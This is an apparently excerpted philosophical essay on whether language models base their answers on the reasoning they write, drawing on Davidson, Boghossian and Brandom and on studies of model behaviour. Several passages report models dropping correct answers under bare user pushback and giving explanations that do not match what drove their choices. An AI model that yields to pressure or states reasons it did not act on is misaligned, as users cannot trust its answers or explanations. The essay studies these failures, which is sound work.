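Alvin Plantinga illustrated the difficulty with a man who suddenly sees Sylvia. He is so rattled that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. When a reason causes a belief that the person does not hold for that reason, the causal chain is called deviant. Davidson faced the same problem with actions. He said that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", and later admitted that he had once expected to be able to explain this phrase without circularity.

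Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes as reasons. This excludes Sylvia, because the fright, the tea and the pain come between her and the belief. The drawback is that a conclusion never rests on the early steps of a long argument. In the train example, 16:15 would rest on "15:40 plus 35 minutes" but not on the departure time of 14:40. McCain accepts this and says that the conclusion still depends on the earlier steps without resting on them.

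Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that indirectness isn't the real problem. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", this may directly cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he has not inferred the second thought from the first.

A language model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its training data contained many copies of a timetable with "35" next to "16:15", so it tends to write "16:15" soon after "35" whenever the subject is trains. Asked about the 14:40, it writes the usual steps: "95 minutes is 1 hour 35; 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40; plus 35 minutes is". The characters "35" then trigger the memorised "16:15", and the model does no addition.

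This case satisfies the simple causal theory. The steps are correct, they support the answer, and part of what the model wrote caused the answer. McCain's condition does not exclude the case either, because the "35" can cause the answer with nothing in between. At most, he could say that the answer is based on the "35" alone and not on the whole sum, but "35" by itself is not a reason for 16:15, just as the depressive's fun is not a reason to think about suffering.

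Deleting the "35" would probably change the answer, as it would if the model had been adding. Changing the departure time would show the difference. If the train leaves at 14:50, the correct steps lead to 16:25, but this model still writes 16:15.

Reasoning can rely on memory. A person adding 35 minutes to 15:40 may remember that 40 and 35 make 75, and they are still reasoning, because the fact they remember connects both numbers to their total. The trouble is that the model memorised a connection between one number and one time of day, which stays the same whenever the train leaves.

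Two other theories described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy try to build this difference into the definition. Ru Ye proposes that a reason must cause the belief, and must do so because the person believes that it supports the belief. This excludes both the spilled tea and the memorised "35". John Turri proposes that the way the reason causes the belief must show one of the person's cognitive traits at work, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern. No such trait leads from the belief about Sylvia to the belief about a sore leg. But Turri counts any disposition to form beliefs in certain circumstances as a cognitive trait, and the model's tendency to write "16:15" after "35" looks like one. He would have to say which habits count as reasoning, which is much the same question as before.

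### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian thinks the depressive's case lacks what he calls taking. On his view, to infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. He offers this "taking condition" as part of what inference is. He does not offer it as a solution to deviant causal chains, since the taking must also cause the conclusion in the right way. His main argument is that reasoning is something people do to find out what follows from what they already believe. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he calls this an agential conception of inference.

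The condition also explains why a scientist may be content to learn that a conclusion is only probable given the evidence, while a mathematician who meant to prove it would be worried. They differ because they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why an ordinary person seems unable to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without a proof, the person can't take the axioms to support it. By the same reasoning, a model that printed the theorem immediately after the axioms would not have inferred it merely by doing so, even if it had never printed a false theorem.

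It is hard to say what taking is, however. It could be a belief that the premises justify the conclusion, but a child may reason without any idea of a premise or of justification. In Boghossian's example, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle by a tree. He reasons that his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so his friend must be behind the hedge.

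A plainer belief would be "if the train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, it arrives at 16:15". If this is one more premise, the thinker has to believe that the larger set of premises supports the conclusion. That requires another belief of the same kind, and so on forever. Lewis Carroll published this regress in 1895. Treating the belief as a background belief instead of a premise doesn't seem to help, because the difference is presumably that the conclusion rests on a premise, and the theory was supposed to explain what resting on something is.

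Replacing the belief with a rule that the thinker intends to follow does not help. As *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* explains, a rule specifies what to do if certain conditions hold, so applying it already requires an inference from the fact that the conditions hold to what the rule requires. The paper nevertheless defends the view that following a rule means acting on an intention, and tries to avoid the regress by giving a different account of what intentions are about.

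Written reasoning clearly illustrates Carroll's point. A model could add the line "these steps show that the train arrives at 16:15", but it would still have to get from that line to the answer, however many more such lines it added. So if a model takes its steps to support its answer, it must do so in its computation rather than in anything it writes.

Wright (2012) responds to the regress by rejecting the taking condition, and supports this by comparing inference with rational action. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference, and that it isn't needed to understand what inference is. He doesn't claim that it is incoherent. Boghossian keeps the condition and suggests accepting the ability to follow a rule as a basic capacity that can't be analysed further.

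One can also stop the regress by building the rule into the thinker. A mind might be built to go from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", whatever p and q are about, without storing that rule as a belief. It would take its premises to support the conclusion only in the sense that it treats all thoughts of that form alike. A calculator adds in this way, without a stored statement about addition. The depressive has no such rule, only a link between two particular subjects. In a language model, the weights would have to provide the rule. Whether they provide a rule or just a large collection of links depends partly on how widely the behaviour extends to new cases.

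Any such proposal must meet an argument from Neta, who points out that a belief can lose its justification even when the reasons for it are still true and there is no evidence against the conclusion. So-Hyun might learn that this dog is not typical of its breed. She still remembers correctly what Chinese Cresteds usually look like, and she has no evidence that the dog is of another breed, but her memory no longer supports her belief as it did. Neta calls this "side defeat". Similarly, someone might tell the model that the two stations may be in different time zones. The departure time and journey length are unaffected, and nothing yet favours another arrival time, but the steps no longer support 16:15 as they did.

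Neta argues that two explanations of side defeat both fail. On the first, the thinker believes that the reason supports the conclusion, and the new information undermines this belief, but this invites Carroll's regress. On the second, the thinker has a disposition to draw such conclusions from such reasons and now has grounds to distrust it, but the depressive may have a disposition like this too. Neta is right at least that a built-in rule can't fully explain side defeat, since a calculator keeps adding no matter what one tells it about time zones, while someone who believes the answer because of the steps should become less sure of it.

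### What a model would need

On a simple causal theory, the written steps are grounds for the answer only if they helped produce it. Swain would also accept steps that had no effect because the model had already recalled the answer from memory, provided that they would have produced the answer otherwise. A doxastic theory requires the model to have an internal state that represents the steps as supporting the answer, but the steps need not have had any effect. For Ye and Boghossian, the model must have such a state, and that state must be part of why the steps led to the answer.

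Apart from the doxastic theory and the allowance that Swain and Korcz make for the lawyer, all the accounts require at least that the answer depend on the text. If the model would have written 16:15 in just the same way without the steps, the steps did not produce its answer. The memorised "35" shows that the answer must also depend on the *content* of the text. Changing 15:40 to 15:50 in the steps should move the answer to 16:25, and replacing "35 minutes" with "thirty-five minutes" should leave it the same. A model that responds only to the characters "35" fails the first test and may well fail the second.

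Even a model that passed both might have reached its answer by a deviant route. Suppose it reads the altered step, infers that the writer expects 16:25, and gives that answer to agree. Its answer then depends on what the step means, but it is not answering 16:25 because 35 minutes after 15:50 is 16:25. Further changes to the text could expose this, such as a deliberate mistake that makes the answer the writer expects differ from the one the figures support. But two routes can give the same answer in every case tested, so researchers may have to examine the computation itself to tell them apart.

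The dispute over taking affects what researchers should look for there. If Wright and Smithies are right, it could be enough that the model adds the times it has written, by a method that works for other times too. If Boghossian is right, the model isn't inferring anything unless it also takes the times to support the answer, even if it adds them perfectly. In that case, what researchers should look for also depends on what taking consists of. Philosophers have proposed rival accounts of this for people, such as a disposition to endorse the step or the act of drawing the conclusion itself.

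## The view that written reasoning is only a by-product of training

Theories of the basing relation differ over what a model would need in order to base its answer on reasons, but they all allow that some model might do so. The by-product view holds that no model does. People who hold this view can accept that the steps a model writes about the train are correct, and even that writing them helps it reach 16:15. But they deny that the model ever infers 16:15 from those steps. In their view, training made the model likely to write steps of this kind and then to write 16:15, and this fully explains what it wrote.

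Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) state this view in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Human writing is full of explanations, so a model trained on it learns how explanations usually begin, continue and end. They argue that asking a model to think step by step improves its answers because the request triggers a style of writing that went with correct solutions in the training data. In an example they made up, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model mentions the battery and thick engine oil, then concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the more likely cause. Floridi and colleagues treat this sentence as a conversational habit, and they seem right, since the user has described nothing except the cold.

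Proponents of this view explain models' successes on hard problems similarly. They say the models have seen many solved examples, like a student who can handle a familiar type of question but not one with a twist. That explanation was more plausible before the AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson describes, since the models had no earlier proof of that conjecture to imitate. However, the main philosophical arguments for the view don't depend on models getting things wrong.

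### Thinkers and their evidence

Stoljar and Zhang's argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

Stoljar and Zhang use "rational" to mean that a thinker responds correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb and colleagues specify that most of the thinker's inferences must be correct, and that an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it arrives at. The first premise is meant to hold only for the most part, so the well-documented biases in human reasoning don't refute it. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining an individual none of whose beliefs ever supports any other. They think it would be better to say that this individual is not a thinker than to call it a hopelessly irrational one.

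The second premise rests on Stoljar and Zhang's claim that a model's beliefs would be about statistical patterns in English text. When the model answers the question about the train, its evidence would then be something like the fact that "16:15" often follows text of this sort. That isn't evidence of when a train arrives, and treating it as such would confuse words with what they stand for. Stoljar and Zhang concede that the model's conclusion might also be about words, which would make its inference correct, but then the model would not be thinking about trains at all.

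If this argument works, it settles the question about stated reasons, because a system that doesn't think has no reasons for anything.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that an irrational system does think, because being irrational means making incorrect inferences, and making any inference is thinking. They find that rival theories of inference agree that an incorrect inference is still an inference. On one of these theories, Buckner's, animals infer by judging how similar one situation is to another. Suppose a lioness has learned that she can safely attack a giraffe when it is stuck in a sandy riverbed. One morning the sand is slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, and she gets kicked in the head. She still made an inference when she judged this situation similar to the earlier ones, even though she was wrong.

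This argument is convincing about individual mistakes, but less so against the case Stoljar and Zhang describe, in which an individual gets nothing right. The student and the lioness get a great deal right, which is partly why we count their mistakes as inferences. Stoljar and Zhang can say that the individual they imagine makes no inferences, good or bad.

The second premise looks more vulnerable. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models' activations represent things in the world and not just words. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists did not describe the board or the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers could use a probe to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white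 or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether the model itself used the board position, since the probe could have computed it from traces of the moves. They altered the activations to represent a different position, and the model's next moves changed to fit it. The moves therefore depended on an internal representation of the position, although the model had only ever received lists of moves.

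Othello is a small world with strict rules, and Goldstein and Levinstein admit that those rules resemble a grammar. They also report later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. For models trained on ordinary text, they cite a study of Llama 2 that found patterns in the model's activations matching the locations of cities and the dates of events. Finding such a pattern doesn't by itself show that the model uses it. Still, Stoljar and Zhang's argument works only if a model's states are about nothing but text, and this evidence makes that hard to assume.

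### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues reach a different sceptical conclusion, that if models think at all, they probably only associate. In association, one thought brings up another because the two are linked, as "Paris" may bring "France" to mind, and reasons for the second thought play no part.

They distinguish association from inference by how each can be changed. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is violently sick. From then on, the smell makes them feel ill. Telling them that the fish was fine and that somebody had poisoned it won't help much, because reasons don't change the link between the smell and the nausea. Extinction and counterconditioning do change associations. In extinction, one member of the pair keeps appearing without the other, as when a dog that salivates at a bell hears it repeatedly without getting food. Counterconditioning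 attaches an opposite value to the response, as when a collar shocks a dog each time it tries to leave the yard.

Their argument is as follows:

- **A1.** If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, and rational considerations cannot, the transition is probably associative.
- **A2.** Extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a language model's mental transitions, and rational considerations cannot.
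- So a language model's mental transitions are probably associative.

To support A2, they consider the ways of changing a model's behaviour. They classify further training on text as extinction. Their toy model stops writing "furiously" after "sleep" because it is trained on many examples of "sleep" without "furiously". They treat training on human ratings as counterconditioning. A model trained on internet forums might tell users "that's a stupid question", and low ratings make this reply less likely. The model need not feel anything for this to count as counterconditioning, because they define a negative value by its effect on behaviour. Changing the settings that control how randomly a program picks tokens also changes the output, but it doesn't act on any particular transition. They compare this to wiring someone's brain so that thoughts of food interrupt their mathematics, which would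 show nothing about how the person did mathematics before.

Gottlieb and colleagues don't discuss written reasoning, but their account easily extends to it. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero when its final answers were right, which strengthened whatever steps it had written on the way. DeepSeek never gave the model a reason to accept a step. On Gottlieb and colleagues' account, the rewards linked types of question to types of step, and types of step to answers.

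Even if all of this describes training accurately, it may not describe what training produces. A child taught to add with nothing but ticks and crosses may end up really adding. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake they call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model can only predict tokens because its developers trained it to predict tokens. Gottlieb and colleagues say they are not making this mistake, and their argument allows that models have minds. But A1 still relies on an inference from the methods that change a process to the nature of that process, and that inference can fail.

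An experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss shows how. Researchers trained a small model on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 24-hour clock, where 3 hours after 23:00 is 02:00. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data, getting all of them right but doing badly on sums outside that data. After thousands more passes through the same data, it did well on the new sums too. The researchers examined its computations and found that it had learned to place numbers on a circle. On a clock with n hours, each number a corresponds to an angle of 2πa/n, and adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum, with any full turns dropped.

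The researchers used the same training method throughout. Early on, the model memorised a set of pairs, which is rightly called association. Later it learned a method that works for numbers it had never seen together. Nobody could have told which of these the model was using just from knowing how it was trained.

Another difficulty with A1 is that there are no good arguments against a correct way of reasoning, so we shouldn't expect arguments to change it. Someone who has worked out an arrival time of 16:15 may hear that the destination is an hour ahead and say 17:15 instead. They include the extra hour in the calculation, but they still add times the same way. If a model also switches to 17:15 at once, without any training, it is doing what the person with the lutefisk could not. It would be strange to fault the model for not also changing how it adds times.

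The evidence on larger models is mixed. Millière and Buckner report a study in which language models had a general mechanism for judging syllogisms on any subject, but knowledge of the world could override it when the two conflicted. People are similarly more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. A model might well infer in some cases and associate in others, so a single verdict on all its transitions is unlikely to be right.

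In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) also challenge the conclusion. If models only associate, they are arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to them. Hofweber and colleagues argue that at least the standards of coherence, which forbid contradictory beliefs and degrees of confidence that don't fit together, do apply to language models. They measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Critics cited by Millière and Buckner doubt that the probability of some words can be used to measure confidence in what they mean. A model might give "16:15" a low probability merely because it is more likely to write "quarter past four".

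### Frozen weights

The remaining way to change what a model does is to talk to it. If someone shows a model that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7, then asks what 4 gives, the model can answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning, and not much like association, especially if the model has found the rule y = 2x + 1. They also grant that users can supply reasons. For example, "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a good reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas.

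But a reason for doing something need not be what moves anyone to do it, as with Davidson's driver, who knew he ought to signal but was only waving. Philosophers call the reason that actually guides someone a motivating reason. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that nothing in a conversation can be a model's motivating reason:

1. A consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if they believe it.
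2. A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights.
3. A conversation doesn't change the weights.
4. So a model can't acquire a belief from a conversation, and nothing it first learns there can be its motivating reason.

The first step is meant to hold on any account of what reasons are. Davidson thought the reason is the belief itself. Others think it is what the person believes, or a fact in the world, but they agree that a person must believe it to act on it.

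Gottlieb and colleagues apply the argument only to what users type, but it also covers what models write. A model's reasoning steps join the same sequence of tokens as the user's question, and writing them doesn't change any weights. Writing that 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40 therefore can't make the model believe that it is now working from 15:40, so that belief can't be why it goes on to write 16:15. Evidence that written reasoning is useful or accurate could refute most arguments for the by-product view, but not this one, because it would apply equally to a model whose written reasoning always led it to the right answer.

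However, this argument has an odd result. The weights may well store the fact that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the argument does not rule out that a model believes this and answers partly for that reason. But the train's 14:40 departure time comes only from the user. The argument therefore implies that a model's reasons could include general facts but never the facts of the particular case, however well the model used them.

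The second step is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues place beliefs in the weights because they think of beliefs as standing states, which a person has even when asleep. Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs, as opposed to occurrent ones, which are present in the mind at the moment. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights would hold its dispositional representations, while its activations would hold its occurrent ones. The activations do change in response to what the model reads. Gottlieb and colleagues count current judgements as thoughts at the beginning of their paper, but their argument from frozen weights is only about standing beliefs.

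In people, a current judgement seems to be enough to count as a reason. Someone with severe amnesia may use a train's departure time to work out when it arrives, then forget the departure time within minutes. We would still count the departure time among their reasons, even though it never reached their long-term memory.

The same text always yields the same activations, so whatever state "14:40" produces is available to the model for as long as "14:40" remains in the conversation. The person with amnesia cannot hold on to a state for that long. This is a reply to a defender of the argument who might object that activations are too short-lived to count.

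It doesn't follow that this state is a belief. According to Millière and Buckner, an activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the model uses that information in producing its output, and the activation can misrepresent the thing. Misrepresentation requires a standard for what the activation is supposed to represent, which many philosophers look for in the history that selected it. Training could supply such a history, so on this theory an origin in training helps make representation possible.

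Goldstein and Levinstein think that beliefs require stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and they leave open whether models have such dispositions. Slightly rewording a question can make a model behave very differently, and they offer two possible explanations for this. Each conversation might in effect create a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing all of them. On the second explanation, models would have beliefs, but their stated reasons would be untrustworthy because they would often write things they didn't believe.

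Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing beliefs to models more directly. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, they start from the ordinary observation that models answer questions. They argue that answering is an action that makes sense only if whoever answers has beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answers is also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to it. But someone who holds the by-product view can say that a model "answers" only in the sense that a calculator does, and whether it answers in the fuller sense is close to what the dispute is about.

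Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a conversation could influence a model rationally without giving it beliefs, by directing its attention. They reply that attention is open to rational criticism only if an inference controls it, as when an employer skips parts of a CV because of a conclusion drawn from a prejudice. We would therefore have to know whether a model makes inferences before we could tell whether a conversation influences it rationally in this way. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who uses attention to prove that models infer. But if it is right, nobody is in a position to assert A2 either, since A2 is the claim that rational considerations *cannot* change a model's transitions.

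### Right for the wrong reasons

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues from experiments that language models lack the basing relation. In each round of the experiments, a model received measurements of a computer system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system's performance, chose a change from a list, and received the results. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5.

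One task was compiler optimisation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and the model could try 12 kinds of hint to make the resulting program run faster. It received indirect measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in the cache, its fastest memory. The other task was hyperparameter tuning, or adjusting the settings used to train a neural network. The model could make 24 kinds of change to the training of a small image classifier, and it received direct measurements of the classifier's errors and how steadily it was training.

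Chacón Sartori calculated how often the change improved the result, and how often the measurements moved as the stated hypothesis implied.

| | Compiler optimisation | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that improved the result | 72% | 60% |
| Hypotheses that matched the measurements | 41% | 90% |
| Gap in percentage points | +31 | −30 |

In one compiler test, the model proposed processing several numbers at once to reduce cache misses. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else must have produced the improvement. In one tuning test, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made training unstable. It then limited the size of each adjustment to the network, and the classifier's error measure rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

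Chacón Sartori concludes that the "because of" relation fails in both tasks. In compiler optimisation, the model acts successfully without a correct explanation, and in tuning, its correct explanations do not lead to successful action.

The two gaps differ by 61 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 33.1 to 91.3, so the true difference could be about 50 per cent smaller or larger. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the rates at 10 to 15 points, because a measurement can move as predicted by coincidence, and a correct hypothesis can concern something that nobody measured. The tasks also differ in more than how much the model could observe. For example, programmers have written about compiler tricks for decades, so the training data probably contained better advice on that task. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks show only that such mismatches are possible, not that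 they are common.

Supplementary tests in the same paper make its findings harder to interpret. When Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could consult, the average success rate on compiler tasks never exceeded 33.3 per cent, compared with 72 per cent in the main experiment. Settings that made the models reason at greater length reduced the share of mismatches from 50 to 20 per cent but produced smaller gains in speed.

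Even if the rates are accurate, they do not show that the explanations played no part in the model's choices. People once drained marshes because they thought bad air from them caused fevers. Draining worked because it got rid of mosquitoes, but the false explanation was still their reason for doing it. The model may likewise have chosen its hint to reduce cache misses and been wrong about why it helped. The tuning example even looks like acting on a diagnosis, since limiting the size of adjustments is a standard remedy for unstable training. A doctor who correctly diagnoses an infection but prescribes an antibiotic that fails has still acted on the diagnosis.

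The rates also don't show how often a correct hypothesis and a successful change occurred in the same round. If both rates cover the same compiler rounds, the two occurred together in at least 13 per cent of rounds (72 + 41 − 100) and at most 41 per cent. So when the hypothesis was correct, the change may have worked anywhere from about a third of the time (13 out of 41) to every time. The overall rates are consistent both with correct hypotheses guiding the model perfectly and with their making no difference.

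Chacón Sartori tested whether the model's hypotheses about processors and training runs were true. Whether they were faithful, meaning that they correctly described what produced the model's choice, is a separate question. A model can choose a change because of a false theory about the processor, or give a true theory that had no influence on its choice. To test faithfulness, one could keep the measurements the same and replace the model's hypothesis with another before it chose. If the original hypothesis was cache misses, for example, the replacement could be the processor's wrong guesses about which instructions come next. If the model chose the same remedy whatever hypothesis it was given, its stated hypothesis would not be the reason for its choice.

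## The view that having reasons means answering for them

Replacing a model's hypothesis before the model chooses would test what caused its choice. One could instead dispute the hypothesis after the model chooses and see whether it keeps its choice. Some philosophers think that having reasons for a claim largely consists in being able to answer for it, and that a speaker's response to such a dispute is therefore more than evidence about their reasons.

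The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this idea its best-known phrase, the "logical space of reasons", in 1956. He argued that to say someone knows something is to place what they say in this space, where people justify their claims, rather than to describe what is going on inside them. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, quotes his similar view of ordinary description, that words describe objects, "rather than merely label" them, only because they locate them in "a space of implications". A parrot taught to squawk "late" whenever a train is late has labelled the train. To describe it, the parrot would have to grasp at least that a late train is not on time.

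### Commitments and challenges

Robert Brandom developed this into an account of assertion. To assert something is to undertake a commitment, and others may ask what entitles the speaker to it. A reason is a further claim that supplies the entitlement or restores it after a challenge. Each party keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. What a claim supports depends on what else the speaker accepts. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) repeats Brandom's example of a red berry, which is probably ripe if it is a raspberry and unripe if it is a blackberry.

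Suppose the model tells a user that her train arrives at 16:15, so she can catch the 16:30 bus. If the model can be committed to anything, it is also committed to consequences it didn't mention, such as that she will be late if someone is meeting her at the station at 16:00. The user then objects that the journey crosses a time zone.

The model could keep its commitment by replying that the line crosses the boundary twice and both stations lie on the same side. Merely repeating "16:15" would not answer her objection. The model could repair the commitment by saying that 16:15 is the time by the clock where she started, and that clocks at her destination will show 17:15 if they are an hour ahead. It would also have to tell her that, in that case, she will miss the 16:30 bus. Or it could abandon the commitment and say that it can't give the local time until it knows which way the clocks change.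 That would be a good response from a speaker who has lost their entitlement. It would be a bad response to accept her correction but still tell her she can catch the 16:30 bus.

A model might also switch to 17:15 only because she objected. She could test this by making an irrelevant objection, such as that the journey crosses a river. A model that answers for its reasons should keep 16:15, since the river doesn't affect the calculation.

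Like Anscombe, Brandom looks to what people say when asked for their reasons, but he adds that their reply binds them. His account requires less than Davidson's about where an answer came from, and more about what happens afterwards. A model that recalled 16:15, and did the sum only when the user asked, could still take responsibility for the sum and give up the answer if the sum failed.

### One answer from Claude Sonnet

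In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It replied that adults should be free to choose their relationships, that such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", and that the risks called for regulation rather than a ban.

Muhammad then used harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, pointing out that governments regulate social media instead of banning it. It did not explain why exploitation should call only for regulation, or how free a choice is when a company has designed its product to manipulate the person choosing.

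Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that companions worsen users' mental health. Claude said this would contradict the benefits it had claimed, and that a ban would become more defensible if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude was better at describing how its view would change than at changing it.

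The last reply seems to me less of a failure than Muhammad makes it.

The user had only asserted that the studies existed, and a careful person who hadn't seen them would say no more than "if the data showed this". Similarly, "17:15 if the clocks are an hour ahead" is the right reply until somebody establishes that they are. The second exchange is better evidence for Muhammad's conclusion, because there Claude accepted the damaging descriptions without changing its argument, but this was still only one conversation with one model.

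### Pushback with and without reasons

Larger studies measure how often models stand by their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a model had answered a question and the user then disagreed without giving a reason. They compared each with the same conversation without the user's remark. In one set of problems, a short program updates two counters over several rounds, and the model has to say how the final value of one counter compares with a threshold.

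Two of the six models tested behaved in opposite ways. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. When the user expressed only mild doubt, the gap widened to 65 points. The model was redoing the sums. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges, and at least 84 per cent of those replies ended on the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view. When it wrote no working, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time.

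Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet's earlier answer with text they had prepared. When the text gave only the correct figure and verdict, pushback made Sonnet 17 to 32 points more likely to drop them. When it included the full working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points, although this protection did not clearly appear again on new problems. Working that contained a planted error also protected a wrong answer. But in response to two expressions of doubt, Sonnet corrected the faulty working in 57 and 38 per cent of replies, and abandoned the sound working in only 6 and 4 per cent. This is close to what Brandom's account requires, at least for one model and one kind of sum.

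Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how four small models respond when the user does supply a reason. When a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When a model answered wrongly, it received relevant evidence, which for mathematical word problems was a worked solution written by a person.

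| Model | Right answers given up under bare pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.9% | 67.3% |

The Llama models changed their answers in both situations, which suggests that contradiction was enough to sway them. Qwen3 rarely changed its answers without being given a reason and usually did when given one. But a model could have copied the answer from the worked solution without following it. All four models also corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same solution as a personal opinion, though presenting it that way doesn't affect whether it is right.

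Training a model to resist pressure does not solve the problem, because it can also make the model less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 this way on fact-checking questions. The rate at which it abandoned right answers fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when shown evidence fell by 53.7 points.

The room a model has to reply matters as well. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the small model Qwen3-4B without giving it a reason. With at most 96 tokens for its reply, its accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Whether pushback helps overall depends on a simple balance. If a model is right on a share *a* of questions, gives up a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy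 changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

If a model's first answers are right 80 per cent of the time, it must correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it abandons right ones to stay at 80 per cent.

Models can be persuaded by things other than good reasoning, and a bad argument can succeed where pressure alone fails. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), the rebuttals that changed models' answers were better reasoned, on average, than the answers they replaced. But the most persuasive style was casual assertion, which succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time and was among the worst at producing corrections.

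### Whether good conduct is enough

Some philosophers would deny that a model has reasons even if it responded perfectly to every challenge. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that models conform to statistical patterns in text and do not follow norms of inference. Brandom denies that following a rule is just behaving regularly. If a model adds times correctly except across midnight, its behaviour fits the rule "add, except across midnight" perfectly. Calling the exception a mistake requires a standard beyond the model's own behaviour. Sambrotta holds that people come under such standards because others correct them and hold them responsible for what they say, whereas training only adjusts a model's statistics. The model's reply about the train would then be a simulated assertion. This resembles the by-product view, except that here the model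 lacks standing among other speakers.

The appeal to statistics is hard to combine with Sambrotta's earlier paper, whose title alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have seen whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. That paper concludes that following a rule is not a matter of inner representations. If so, the statistical nature of a model's inner workings shouldn't disqualify it from following rules. The earlier paper argues instead that people can't hold machines responsible because machines can't appreciate punishment or reward. Even if that is true, someone indifferent to blame can still have reasons for thinking that a train arrives at 16:15.

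Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models because it explains meaning by the inferences that connect sentences, and so can be applied without deciding whether models have intentions or minds. They find a source of norms in the human ratings used in training. Their argument supports the claim that a model's sentences have meaning, but this doesn't show that the model is committed to them. A printed timetable also has meaning, but only the railway is committed to the times printed in it. Leighton (2025) takes the middle position that models are sensitive to norms without being responsible to them, which fits Sonnet's behaviour in the counter problems.

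Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, asks for much less than Brandom does. People who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a list of activations, just as they don't expect a friend to report on neurons. Since models can give justifications of this kind, Choi rejects the complaint that they cannot explain themselves.

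Choi is right about what people usually ask for, but any good argument for an answer would meet this standard, even one the speaker could give up without changing their answer. Suppose the model defends 16:15 with the sum, concedes that the time zone makes the sum wrong, and then defends 16:15 by saying that trains on this line usually arrive then. Each defence might look reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the answer never depended on the sum, and one has to challenge the model to discover this.

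### Who would be bound

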